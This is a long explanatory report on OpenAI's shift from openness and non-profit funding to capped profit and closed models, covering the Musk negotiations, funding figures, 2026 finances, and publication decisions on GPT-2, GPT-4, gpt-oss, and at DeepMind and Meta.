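As in the race models, a lead gives a laboratory time to be cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is two years ahead of its closest rival and a safety method would delay it by one year. It can use the method and still finish first. If publication has cut the lead to six months, it can no longer do both. The 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a similar result if one crudely represents shared methods by a lower μ, the range of skill among the teams. With two teams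 and e = 1, halving μ from 1 to 0.5 halves the leader's average safety from 1/3 to 1/6.

Alexander's argument depends on a careless developer running the published work, but in Bostrom's, harm can occur even if every developer is conscientious, because none of them has time to spare. This difference matters for OpenAI. Bostrom's argument also doesn't require a hard takeoff, only a close race when the first dangerous system is within reach.

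OpenAI's founders could answer that they wanted to close the gap. They did not want Google to have a two-year lead because they did not trust it to spend the time on safety, and a lead is useful only if the leader does so. Bostrom accepted that openness might stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI. Weighing this against a tighter race again depends on whether one trusts Google with a lead, though publishing helps every competitor, including ones the founders had never heard of.

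His analysis also blurs the line between safety and competition in the Charter's clause on publishing. If a lead gives a laboratory time for precautions, anything that protects the lead, including trade secrets, can count as a safety measure. The leader of any laboratory could make this argument sincerely, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the laboratory was withholding a method to protect the public or to benefit itself. A fair test is whether the laboratory keeps publishing its safety research and uses any of its lead to take precautions. Bostrom thought publishing safety research was beneficial on either view, and OpenAI expected it to become more important.

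### A promise with reservations or a conditional policy

Critics can read these documents as a public promise that the founders made with private reservations. Altman's June 2015 plan told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Three weeks before the launch, he was planning for the board to approve dangerous releases. Then he told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, leaving out the exceptions he plainly knew about.

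On a more charitable reading, openness was a conditional policy, and the founders partly disclosed the conditions at the time. The original announcement included the word "safely", and the certificate included "when applicable". In January 2016, the month of Sutskever's email, Brockman said while answering questions online that OpenAI's only immutable goal was its mission and that "everything else is a tactic". He said that being quite open was the best tactic for now, but that this might change. He also said that an important collaboration might require OpenAI to write proprietary code for a company, though he expected this to be very rare. His answer to Wired two months later was also meant for publication. Anyone who followed OpenAI closely in early 2016 could have learned that it might one day publish less.

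The charitable reading fits nearly everything the founders wrote, and the critical one fits what Altman said to Levy. The policy was conditional from the beginning, so the January emails do not prove a secret plan to abandon openness. But the founders left out the conditions when they had the largest audience and when they most needed recruits. They also kept quiet about one of their reasons. A researcher who turned down a much larger salary because OpenAI was open would have wanted to know that its research director valued sharing everything as a way to recruit, and was sure of its value only in the short term.

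Musk, by contrast, cannot easily claim that OpenAI misled him about sharing its science, because Sutskever told him all this plainly and Musk agreed. But he agreed to OpenAI holding research back as AI became dangerous, and neither man mentioned holding it back to make money.

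## What the funding records and negotiations show

OpenAI had little reason to think about making money in January 2016, because its founders expected donors to pay for the research. By the summer of 2017 the founders were negotiating over shares, and by 2019 OpenAI had taken on investors. OpenAI says it took investors because AGI needed far more compute than donations could buy.

### What became of the billion dollars

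After Musk complained in March 2023 that he had given OpenAI its first $100 million, the technology news site TechCrunch (2023) examined the non-profit's tax and state filings. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy* relays the main finding, that the non-profit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, about 13 per cent of the $1 billion announced at launch. The backers named in 2015 included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Thiel, Amazon, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC Research, a non-profit that grew out of Y Combinator. YC Research gave nothing. Altman lent $3.75 million and then forgave the debt. OpenAI's own count of its donations is about the same, so the size of the shortfall is not in serious doubt.

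The founders said at the launch that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years, so a slow start did not break any promise. But the gap Musk had offered to cover ended up being more than $860 million.

Musk's own share is harder to pin down. Within weeks of claiming $100 million, he told the television channel CNBC that the figure was "on the order of $50 million". Three more careful figures have appeared since:

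- $38 million, which Musk gave the jury in 2026. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, quotes him calling it "essentially free funding".
- More than $44 million, in the complaint with which Musk began his first suit in February 2024.
- Less than $45 million, from OpenAI.

The second and third figures agree, and the first may leave out rent. According to The Verge's *After I received these reassurances*, Musk testified that he had donated $5 million a quarter and had also paid $3 million a year for OpenAI's main office for "some period of time," possibly through 2020. Two years of rent would account for the $6 million difference between $38 million and $44 million. This explanation is a guess, but it doesn't require anyone to have lied.

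TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million in the filings to Musk, but this is weak evidence that he gave no more than that. Wealthy people often donate through intermediaries such as Fidelity Charitable, and the recipient's records may then list the intermediary instead of the donor.

On any of the three figures, Musk provided between 28 and 34 per cent of the total. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash contributions. Both can be true if the other donors gave most of their money later, as Altman's testimony suggests. In The Verge's trial update *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, Altman describes OpenAI running "on a shoestring" after Musk stopped paying. Altman set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million. The main donors were foundations belonging to Hoffman and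 Moskovitz, Fidelity Charitable, the video game executive Gabe Newell, Amazon's cloud computing business, and Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. When Musk left the board, OpenAI listed Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, among its new donors and said that Musk would continue to donate.

### Microsoft's offer of 2016

OpenAI could also save money by getting computing at a discount. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk a draft agreement under which Microsoft would supply computing with a list price of $60 million over three years for $10 million. The $50 million discount from list price was more than Musk ever gave OpenAI. In return, OpenAI would try Microsoft's software, promote it to other researchers and announce the partnership at a Microsoft conference.

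Musk replied that the offer made him "feel nauseous". He objected to a clause committing OpenAI to "evangelize" for Microsoft, and he wanted no contract, only spare computing time that either side could withdraw. Altman said he had felt the same about the clause, but that the research team wanted to be certain the machines would be available. Within four days, Microsoft had dropped the promotional duties and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time. Musk accepted on the condition that Microsoft not use OpenAI in its marketing. He thought it was worth far more than $50 million not to seem to be working for Microsoft's marketing department.

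In 2016 OpenAI could turn down a large company's terms and get better ones. It had enough money for the experiments it wanted to run, and Sutskever still believed that ideas mattered more than computing clusters. But the team already wanted guaranteed computing capacity, an early sign that this would change.

### The compute argument of 2017

Sutskever set out the new view in an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, which OpenAI later published. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing and cannot improve it quickly. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The amount of computing a laboratory can do in about a week therefore limits what it can discover.

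He compared this with physics, where no amount of cleverness helps if the particle accelerator is too small. He admitted that several key ideas for AGI were still missing, such as how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another. But he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to run the right experiments in a week or so. Eighteen months earlier, he had called the lack of ideas the main obstacle.

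The email included estimates of how many graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, each competitor had.

| Laboratory | Estimated GPUs, July 2017 |
|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 |
| Facebook AI Research | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher for exploratory work, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for its Go-playing system, AlphaGo |
| OpenAI | 600, with a plan to reach 5,000 as soon as possible |

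These figures are a competitor's guesses, and the chips were not all equally fast. If the guesses are roughly right, Google Brain had more than 160 times as many chips as OpenAI and would still have had twenty times as many after the planned expansion. DeepMind was also short of chips, and Sutskever had heard that Google Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's share.

Sutskever estimated that the expansion would cost no more than $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, which even the donations OpenAI actually received could cover. He worried about the years after that, when hardware spending would have to rise exponentially. He thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He did not give a growth rate, but if spending had risen tenfold each year from $12 million, it would have passed $10 billion in three years.

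His forecasts were too optimistic. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, but it was not solved by 2020. He also thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He was right that costs would rise and, if anything, underestimated them, as OpenAI's later spending shows.

By July 2017, OpenAI's research director also wanted more than parity with Google. One item on his list was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras, which he thought would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. He needed investors to carry out this plan.

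### The talks about a for-profit company

The founders agreed quickly that OpenAI should change its structure. On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk thought the non-profit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and that Sutskever and Brockman himself agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested this might be another reason to change course. On 11 August OpenAI's system beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

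They then had to decide who would own and control the company. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, summarised Brockman and Sutskever's position for him on 28 August. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time, but not an arrangement that let any one person keep absolute control of AGI. They also wanted to raise well over $100 million at the start, since a single data centre would cost that much. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should start their own company, but the talks continued.

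In early September, Brockman described Musk as fairly immovable about owning 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. On 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which investors, chiefly himself, would appoint four directors, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to twelve or sixteen members, and at sixteen his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum.

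Although a quarter of the votes is far from dictatorship, Musk's terms would give him a board majority that he could lose only if the people he had appointed agreed. He would appoint four of the first seven directors, and all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new member, so any two could stop the board from growing. According to OpenAI, he also required the post of chief executive, and on 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, to serve as the new company.

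Sutskever and Brockman almost accepted, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They objected that the founders had set out to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They gave two reasons for not relying on his assurance that he did not want to control the final AGI. First, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Second, he had argued that their freedom to resign would restrain him, but they thought that once the company was on its way to AGI, it would matter more than any individual who might leave.

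They were holding a friend to the standard that Musk and Altman had applied to Google, that good intentions do not make up for unchecked power. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control, and they told Altman that they could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

Musk answered nine minutes later. He called the letter "the final straw" and said he would not fund OpenAI again until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. Hoffman later covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money.

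OpenAI wrote in 2026 that Musk had wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and had talked about his children controlling AGI. According to Geo News' *Jury tosses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, citing statute of limitations* (2026), Altman told the jury that Musk had suggested his control "should pass to my children" if he died. These claims come from Musk's opponents in a lawsuit, but his own email of 13 September is enough to support the criticism of his terms. It contains the demand for initial control and the rule that could have prolonged it.

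### Three proposals in 2018

The founders kept the non-profit and resumed fundraising, but they now thought it needed much more money than they had previously estimated. They told Musk they would eventually have to raise $10 billion. He said donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure. Several proposals followed over the next few months.

One way OpenAI considered raising money was an initial coin offering, in which an organisation sells newly created digital tokens. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 that it should raise $10 billion this way, through a for-profit subsidiary. On 21 January Altman warned him that some of the safety team were worried about unintended effects. Ten days later Musk withdrew his support because he thought the offering would cause a "massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone connected with it. OpenAI says its other leaders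 had also stopped favouring the idea by then.

Musk proposed instead to move OpenAI into Tesla. According to OpenAI, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, with exponential increases to follow. This would have solved the money problem for some years, but Sutskever and Brockman had already objected in September that Tesla had a duty to maximise returns to its shareholders. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. The merger would also have given Musk much of the control that his colleagues had just refused him.

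The proposal that survived was to cap investors' returns. Zilis told Musk on 25 March that Altman was considering having four or five large companies invest, with returns of up to 50 times their money if OpenAI built a profitable form of AGI. She thought the companies seemed willing to invest just for access to the technology. Altman expected Hoffman to provide much of the first round.

### Karpathy's argument about open research

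Andrej Karpathy, the founding researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI in 2017 to work on Tesla's self-driving software, made the fullest case for Tesla. On 31 January 2018 he sent Musk a chart showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference and the top universities between 20 and 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". That night Karpathy explained in a longer email why he thought OpenAI's approach might be doing harm.

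He argued that compute, data and infrastructure drive progress in AI, while the basic algorithms have hardly changed since the 1990s. When a laboratory publishes a better algorithm, any competitor can reproduce it almost at once. But an algorithm does little until somebody runs it at great scale, which Google could do and OpenAI could not. He concluded that by publishing without the capital to compete, OpenAI was giving Google its advances "for free" and "might in fact be making things worse".

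The figures supported him. He estimated DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute. By that estimate, OpenAI's donors gave less in six years than DeepMind spent in one. Alphabet made a profit of about $20 billion that year and could pay those expenses with a little over 1 per cent of it.

Alexander had worried in 2015 that openness would help the most careless developer, whereas Karpathy worried that it would help the richest. Karpathy's objection was more serious for OpenAI because its founders had wanted openness to spread power. If compute decides who benefits from a published method, publishing concentrates power further. That would not necessarily make the world more dangerous. In the race models, a leader with a longer lead can be more cautious, so helping Google does harm only if one already distrusts Google. OpenAI also benefited from Google's openness,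 building its GPT language models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

Karpathy's proposed solution was less convincing than his account of the problem. He thought a for-profit OpenAI might attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would distract it and investors would push it in the wrong directions. He worked for Tesla and was writing to its chief executive when he proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow", help it finish a fully self-driving car within two or three years, and fund itself from the resulting sales. He saw no other option that might give OpenAI capital on Google's scale within a decade. Tesla did not finish the car in that time, and OpenAI found its capital elsewhere, but his warning about products and investors has proved sound.

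Brockman replied to Musk the same evening, saying that OpenAI should expand on its own. He said the people he had spoken to had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and said that to keep it, OpenAI must try its best to remain a non-profit. It was difficult to take investments while remaining a non-profit, and the capped return was an attempt to do both.

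On 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, Musk told his former colleagues that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Both men were thinking about whether OpenAI could keep up with Google, since it was not about to close.

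### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019. With a cap of 100, an investor receives whatever the stake earns, up to 100 times the amount invested, and the non-profit receives the rest.

An investor who puts in $10 million can therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the stake earns $5 billion, the investor takes $1 billion and the non-profit $4 billion. If it earns $800 million, the investor keeps all of it. Under the 50-fold cap that Altman was considering a year earlier, the investor would have kept $500 million and the non-profit would have received the other $300 million. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

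A cap this high does little to change how a company behaves before reaching it. An investor whose stake has grown thirtyfold still gains from further profit, just as a Google shareholder would. The cap removes the investor's reason to want more only after a success that few companies ever achieve. It was mainly a rule for dividing an enormous fortune, which OpenAI expected because it predicted that AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe its investors and staff.

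Other terms were better suited to resisting commercial pressure. The draft that Altman sent Musk on 6 March gave the non-profit's board control of the company and required investors to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it. These protections depended on directors being willing to use them. OpenAI dropped the profit cap when it restructured in 2025.

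The same draft described a company of about 100 employees that would concentrate "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". The company hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI, with some licensing in the meantime. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

### Microsoft's investments and OpenAI's finances in 2026

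Altman mentioned in the email with the draft that OpenAI was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that year, which Business 2 Community connects to OpenAI's growing need for computing. The usual figure for Microsoft's total investment is $13 billion, which Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人马斯克为何反目* (2026) repeats. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives a figure of more than $100 billion since 2019 without explaining it. That figure may include data centres that Microsoft built for OpenAI's use, or it may be wrong.

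In 2016, Musk worried about looking like Microsoft's marketing department. In October 2022, after reading that investors valued OpenAI at about $20 billion, he complained to Altman that it was "a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it felt bad, but wrote that he had seen no alternative, given the capital OpenAI needed. In 2024, Musk alleged that OpenAI had become Microsoft's "closed-source de facto subsidiary" (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*).

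Donations meanwhile almost stopped. TechStory puts 2021 donations at $3,066. The non-profit's gross receipts, which include income other than donations, were $3.48 million in 2020, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, and OpenAI reported $691,271 for 2024. The non-profit had shifted from raising money to owning shares in the company, and its value now depends on those shares.

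In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and on 8 June it confidentially filed for a stock market listing (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In September it hoped to raise at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but investors were less keen than it had expected, and it lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

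Reports of how much OpenAI has raised differ, and all rely on unnamed sources. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) says OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts the amount at $15 billion. On 1 December, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the round was still open and that OpenAI now planned to list its shares in the first half of 2027. These accounts may describe different stages of one round. OpenAI has not confirmed the amount or the valuation.

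OpenAI keeps seeking money because it spends far more than it earns, according to its reported accounts. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second. Interfax-Ukraine reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter before $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which matches the loss of about $13.5 billion that Exame reports with such pay included. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, which would require sales to triple in a year. Its planned spending on compute is larger still and has changed often. Altman spoke in November 2025 of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but by February 2026 the company was reportedly telling investors to expect around $600 billion by 2030.

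In 2017 Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI. OpenAI now loses more than $10 billion in three months. It had meant to put off commercial products until it had built AGI, but it now has nearly 100 million paying customers.

### Whether capital left no choice

OpenAI said in 2024 that everyone involved had understood by 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and that nobody, least of all Musk, had expected a non-profit to raise that much. Emails from that time confirm that the founders believed this, but they also mention other ways to proceed.

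OpenAI could have raised more from donations than it did. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman also mentioned that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disliked the idea of OpenAI becoming a for-profit and might give much more if it remained a non-profit. Altman suggested $100 million, though Karnofsky had not committed to it. OpenAI's needs were still modest. Brockman noted that November that it could use at most $150 million in 2018, and that more money would not make it move faster at that point.

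OpenAI could probably have stayed a non-profit for another year or two, but it could not have trained the largest models on donations. Even with a famous team and several billionaires behind it, it raised less than half of its target for 2018, and nothing in the record suggests that donors would ever have given billions a year.

Governments can spend billions on research, and Altman's first email had compared the project to the Manhattan Project, which a government paid for. In July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a three-stage path for OpenAI: a research non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and then a "government project", with two question marks for the date. The founders evidently thought that AGI might end up in public hands. The published emails don't mention any request for public money, though the rest of Brockman's message is blacked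 out. A government might have refused, wanted military uses, or been too slow. State funding would also have put the technology under one powerful owner, although one that voters could remove. The founders may have had good reasons for leaving government until last, but since there is no sign that they asked it for money, it is hard to say that the need for capital left them no choice.

OpenAI could also have stopped trying to build AGI first. It might instead have studied safety, advised governments and tested other laboratories' systems, which would have cost millions rather than billions. The Charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 allowed for this in principle, since OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Karpathy's objection to open research is much weaker here, because it would be a success if Google copied a better safety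 method for free.

The founders had serious reasons to reject the smaller role. Researchers who want to study the most capable systems need access to them, and in 2018 that would have meant relying on Google's goodwill, which DeepMind's founders had found unreliable. Many of OpenAI's best people had also joined to build AGI and might have left otherwise. The Charter stated that safety and policy work alone would not be enough, and that OpenAI had to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affected society. Accepting that means accepting the need for investors, but it was a strategic judgement that the founders had made before they looked for the money.

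## What the laboratories have published and withheld

After 2019, OpenAI could have withheld a result because publishing it might help someone do harm or because it might help a competitor. In its Charter, OpenAI had named only safety and security as reasons to publish less. Outsiders seldom see how a company makes these decisions, but they can sometimes tell which reason mattered more from what it released and when.

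In its first years OpenAI gave away papers and software. In April 2016 it released Gym, a collection of standard tasks, including Atari games, for comparing programs that learn by trial and error. In 2018 it published the first of its GPT language models, with the code and weights. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, and openness helped it hire, so these releases are weak evidence of what it would do once openness conflicted with its interests.

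### GPT-2

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is the best test of its motives, because it came more than a year before the company had a product to protect. GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It was trained on 8 million web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, warned that people could use such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and released a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of the size.

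OpenAI quoted the Charter's warning that it would publish less, and called the decision an experiment that might be wrong. It knew that some other groups could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what to do about such systems. In May it adopted "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and looking for harm after each one.

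| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI said about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many other groups could already train a system this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

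OpenAI gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million in its earlier posts, so both sets of figures are in circulation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the staged release, explains that OpenAI left time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. When OpenAI released the 774-million version in August, it said in the same post that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November Cornell had scored the models for credibility out of 10, with 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI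 argued that the small difference between the last two made releasing the full model more acceptable. That is reasonable, but it also means that a model almost as persuasive had been public since August.

The delay did not produce a reliable way to detect GPT-2's output. In August OpenAI thought a usable detector would have to be between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accurate, and the one it released in November caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. That is too low when most articles are genuine. If 100 of 10,000 articles are synthetic and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it catches 95 synthetic articles and wrongly flags 495 genuine ones.

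OpenAI's finding about misuse is also limited. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no working code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Only the smaller versions had been public until then, so the lack of known misuse could mean either that the caution had worked or that there had been little to fear.

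Outsiders disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, concentrated on the case for release, which its author thought had received too little thoughtful attention. According to the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the decision annoyed many researchers, who could not replicate the results without the code and training details. But OpenAI had published enough of the science for newcomers to repeat its work without the weights. The same article reports that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background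 in language modelling, replicated GPT-2 in August.

OpenAI chose GPT-2's testers itself. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), later recommended improving staged release by having a neutral board choose who gets early access, since testers chosen by the developer may fear losing that access if they publish something unflattering.

Safety is still the best explanation for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI published the method, shared the larger models with universities and gave everyone the full weights after nine months, whereas a company protecting a commercial asset would have kept the method secret. The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI created its capped-profit company less than a month after the announcement and was already talking to investors. An AI too dangerous to release is good publicity for a company that needs money, and the announcement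 ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. By November, OpenAI also had little to lose from the full release, because Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters and other groups had released larger language models. Publicity might explain the dramatic announcement, but not nine months of research into misuse.

### From GPT-3 to gpt-oss

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI did not release the weights. In June it began to offer the model through a paid interface, or API, which lets customers send text to OpenAI's computers and receive text back without getting a copy of the model.

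OpenAI gave three reasons for this arrangement: the income would pay for research, the model was too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. The last is an advantage for safety, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. That advantage is lost if the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. An API serves revenue as well as safety, so OpenAI's choice of an API is not evidence of which it cared about more.

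That September, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to use the underlying model in its own products, while everyone else had to use the API. Giving a model to one large company is safer than giving it to the public, but safety does not explain why the licence had to be exclusive, or why it went to OpenAI's largest investor.

OpenAI also began to withhold details of how it built its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report contained about a hundred pages of test results and safety assessment, but left out the model's size, hardware, amount of compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

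The day after GPT-4's release, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition for withholding details of the model, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly, because it would make no sense to open-source something as powerful as AGI. His ranking is unusually good evidence of OpenAI's motives, since safety was the more flattering explanation. It also fits what OpenAI left out, such as the number of parameters in GPT-4, which would help a rival laboratory plan its next model but would not help a spammer much.

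Sutskever said that the earlier policy of sharing everything had been a mistake. He could have said, consistent with his 2016 email to Musk, that the time for it was over. His answer makes it harder to describe the change as a plan that OpenAI had followed all along.

OpenAI may also have withheld details of its training data to avoid giving evidence to people who wanted to sue it, though it did not cite any legal reason. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for training on their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

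OpenAI continued to publish safety work and used some of its lead for precautions. It published an assessment of GPT-4's dangers alongside the technical report and said it had spent six months making the model safer before releasing it. This gives some support to its claim that it withheld details about GPT-4 for safety, though by Sutskever's own account safety was not the main reason.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but not their training data. This time competition was a reason for openness, as it had been in Altman's 2022 email to the board. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

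To test the safety of the larger gpt-oss model, OpenAI trained it for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. The model was also less capable than OpenAI's best, GPT-5, which the company released two days later and kept closed. Epoch AI, a research institute, scores the gpt-oss model at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Safety is a good reason to withhold only the stronger model, but so is OpenAI's commercial interest in selling access to it.

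### DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had become much less willing to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the papers on the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models.

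According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back research in which Google's models performed worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding the unfavorable comparisons protects Google's products and has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Withholding the research on OpenAI's models is harder to attribute to commercial advantage, since a company usually gains when the public learns of a competitor's faults. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to keep attackers from learning about the weaknesses. The scientists spoke anonymously, and some may have resented having their own papers delayed. But a six-month wait for "strategic" work is easier to explain as a commercial policy than as a safety measure, because a dangerous method is usually still dangerous six months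 later.

Meta, formerly called Facebook, released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 onwards. Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that this did not undermine Meta's business because Meta did not sell access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a model that Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. The Hindustan Times reported that in August Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

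In 2024 Zuckerberg explained that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not sell access to them. Meta has less reason to do so once it offers a model through an API, so safety may not have been its only reason for closing Muse Spark. But Zuckerberg had announced the safety reason about eight months before Muse Spark, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have released Muse Glimmer's weights. It is unclear from the two releases whether safety or revenue decided Meta's choice.

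### Scores for transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index, scores companies across the industry on their openness, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Open weights account for only one point. The other indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and compute), the model itself, and how people use it after release.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
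|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers collected | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, researchers' own collection for six | 41 | 95 |

The averages suggest that transparency rose and then fell back, but each edition used a different method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, these companies disclosed new information on almost 17 indicators in their reports, which accounts for much of the rise. Some of the new disclosures were modest, such as a company's statement that it used no human labour to create its training data.

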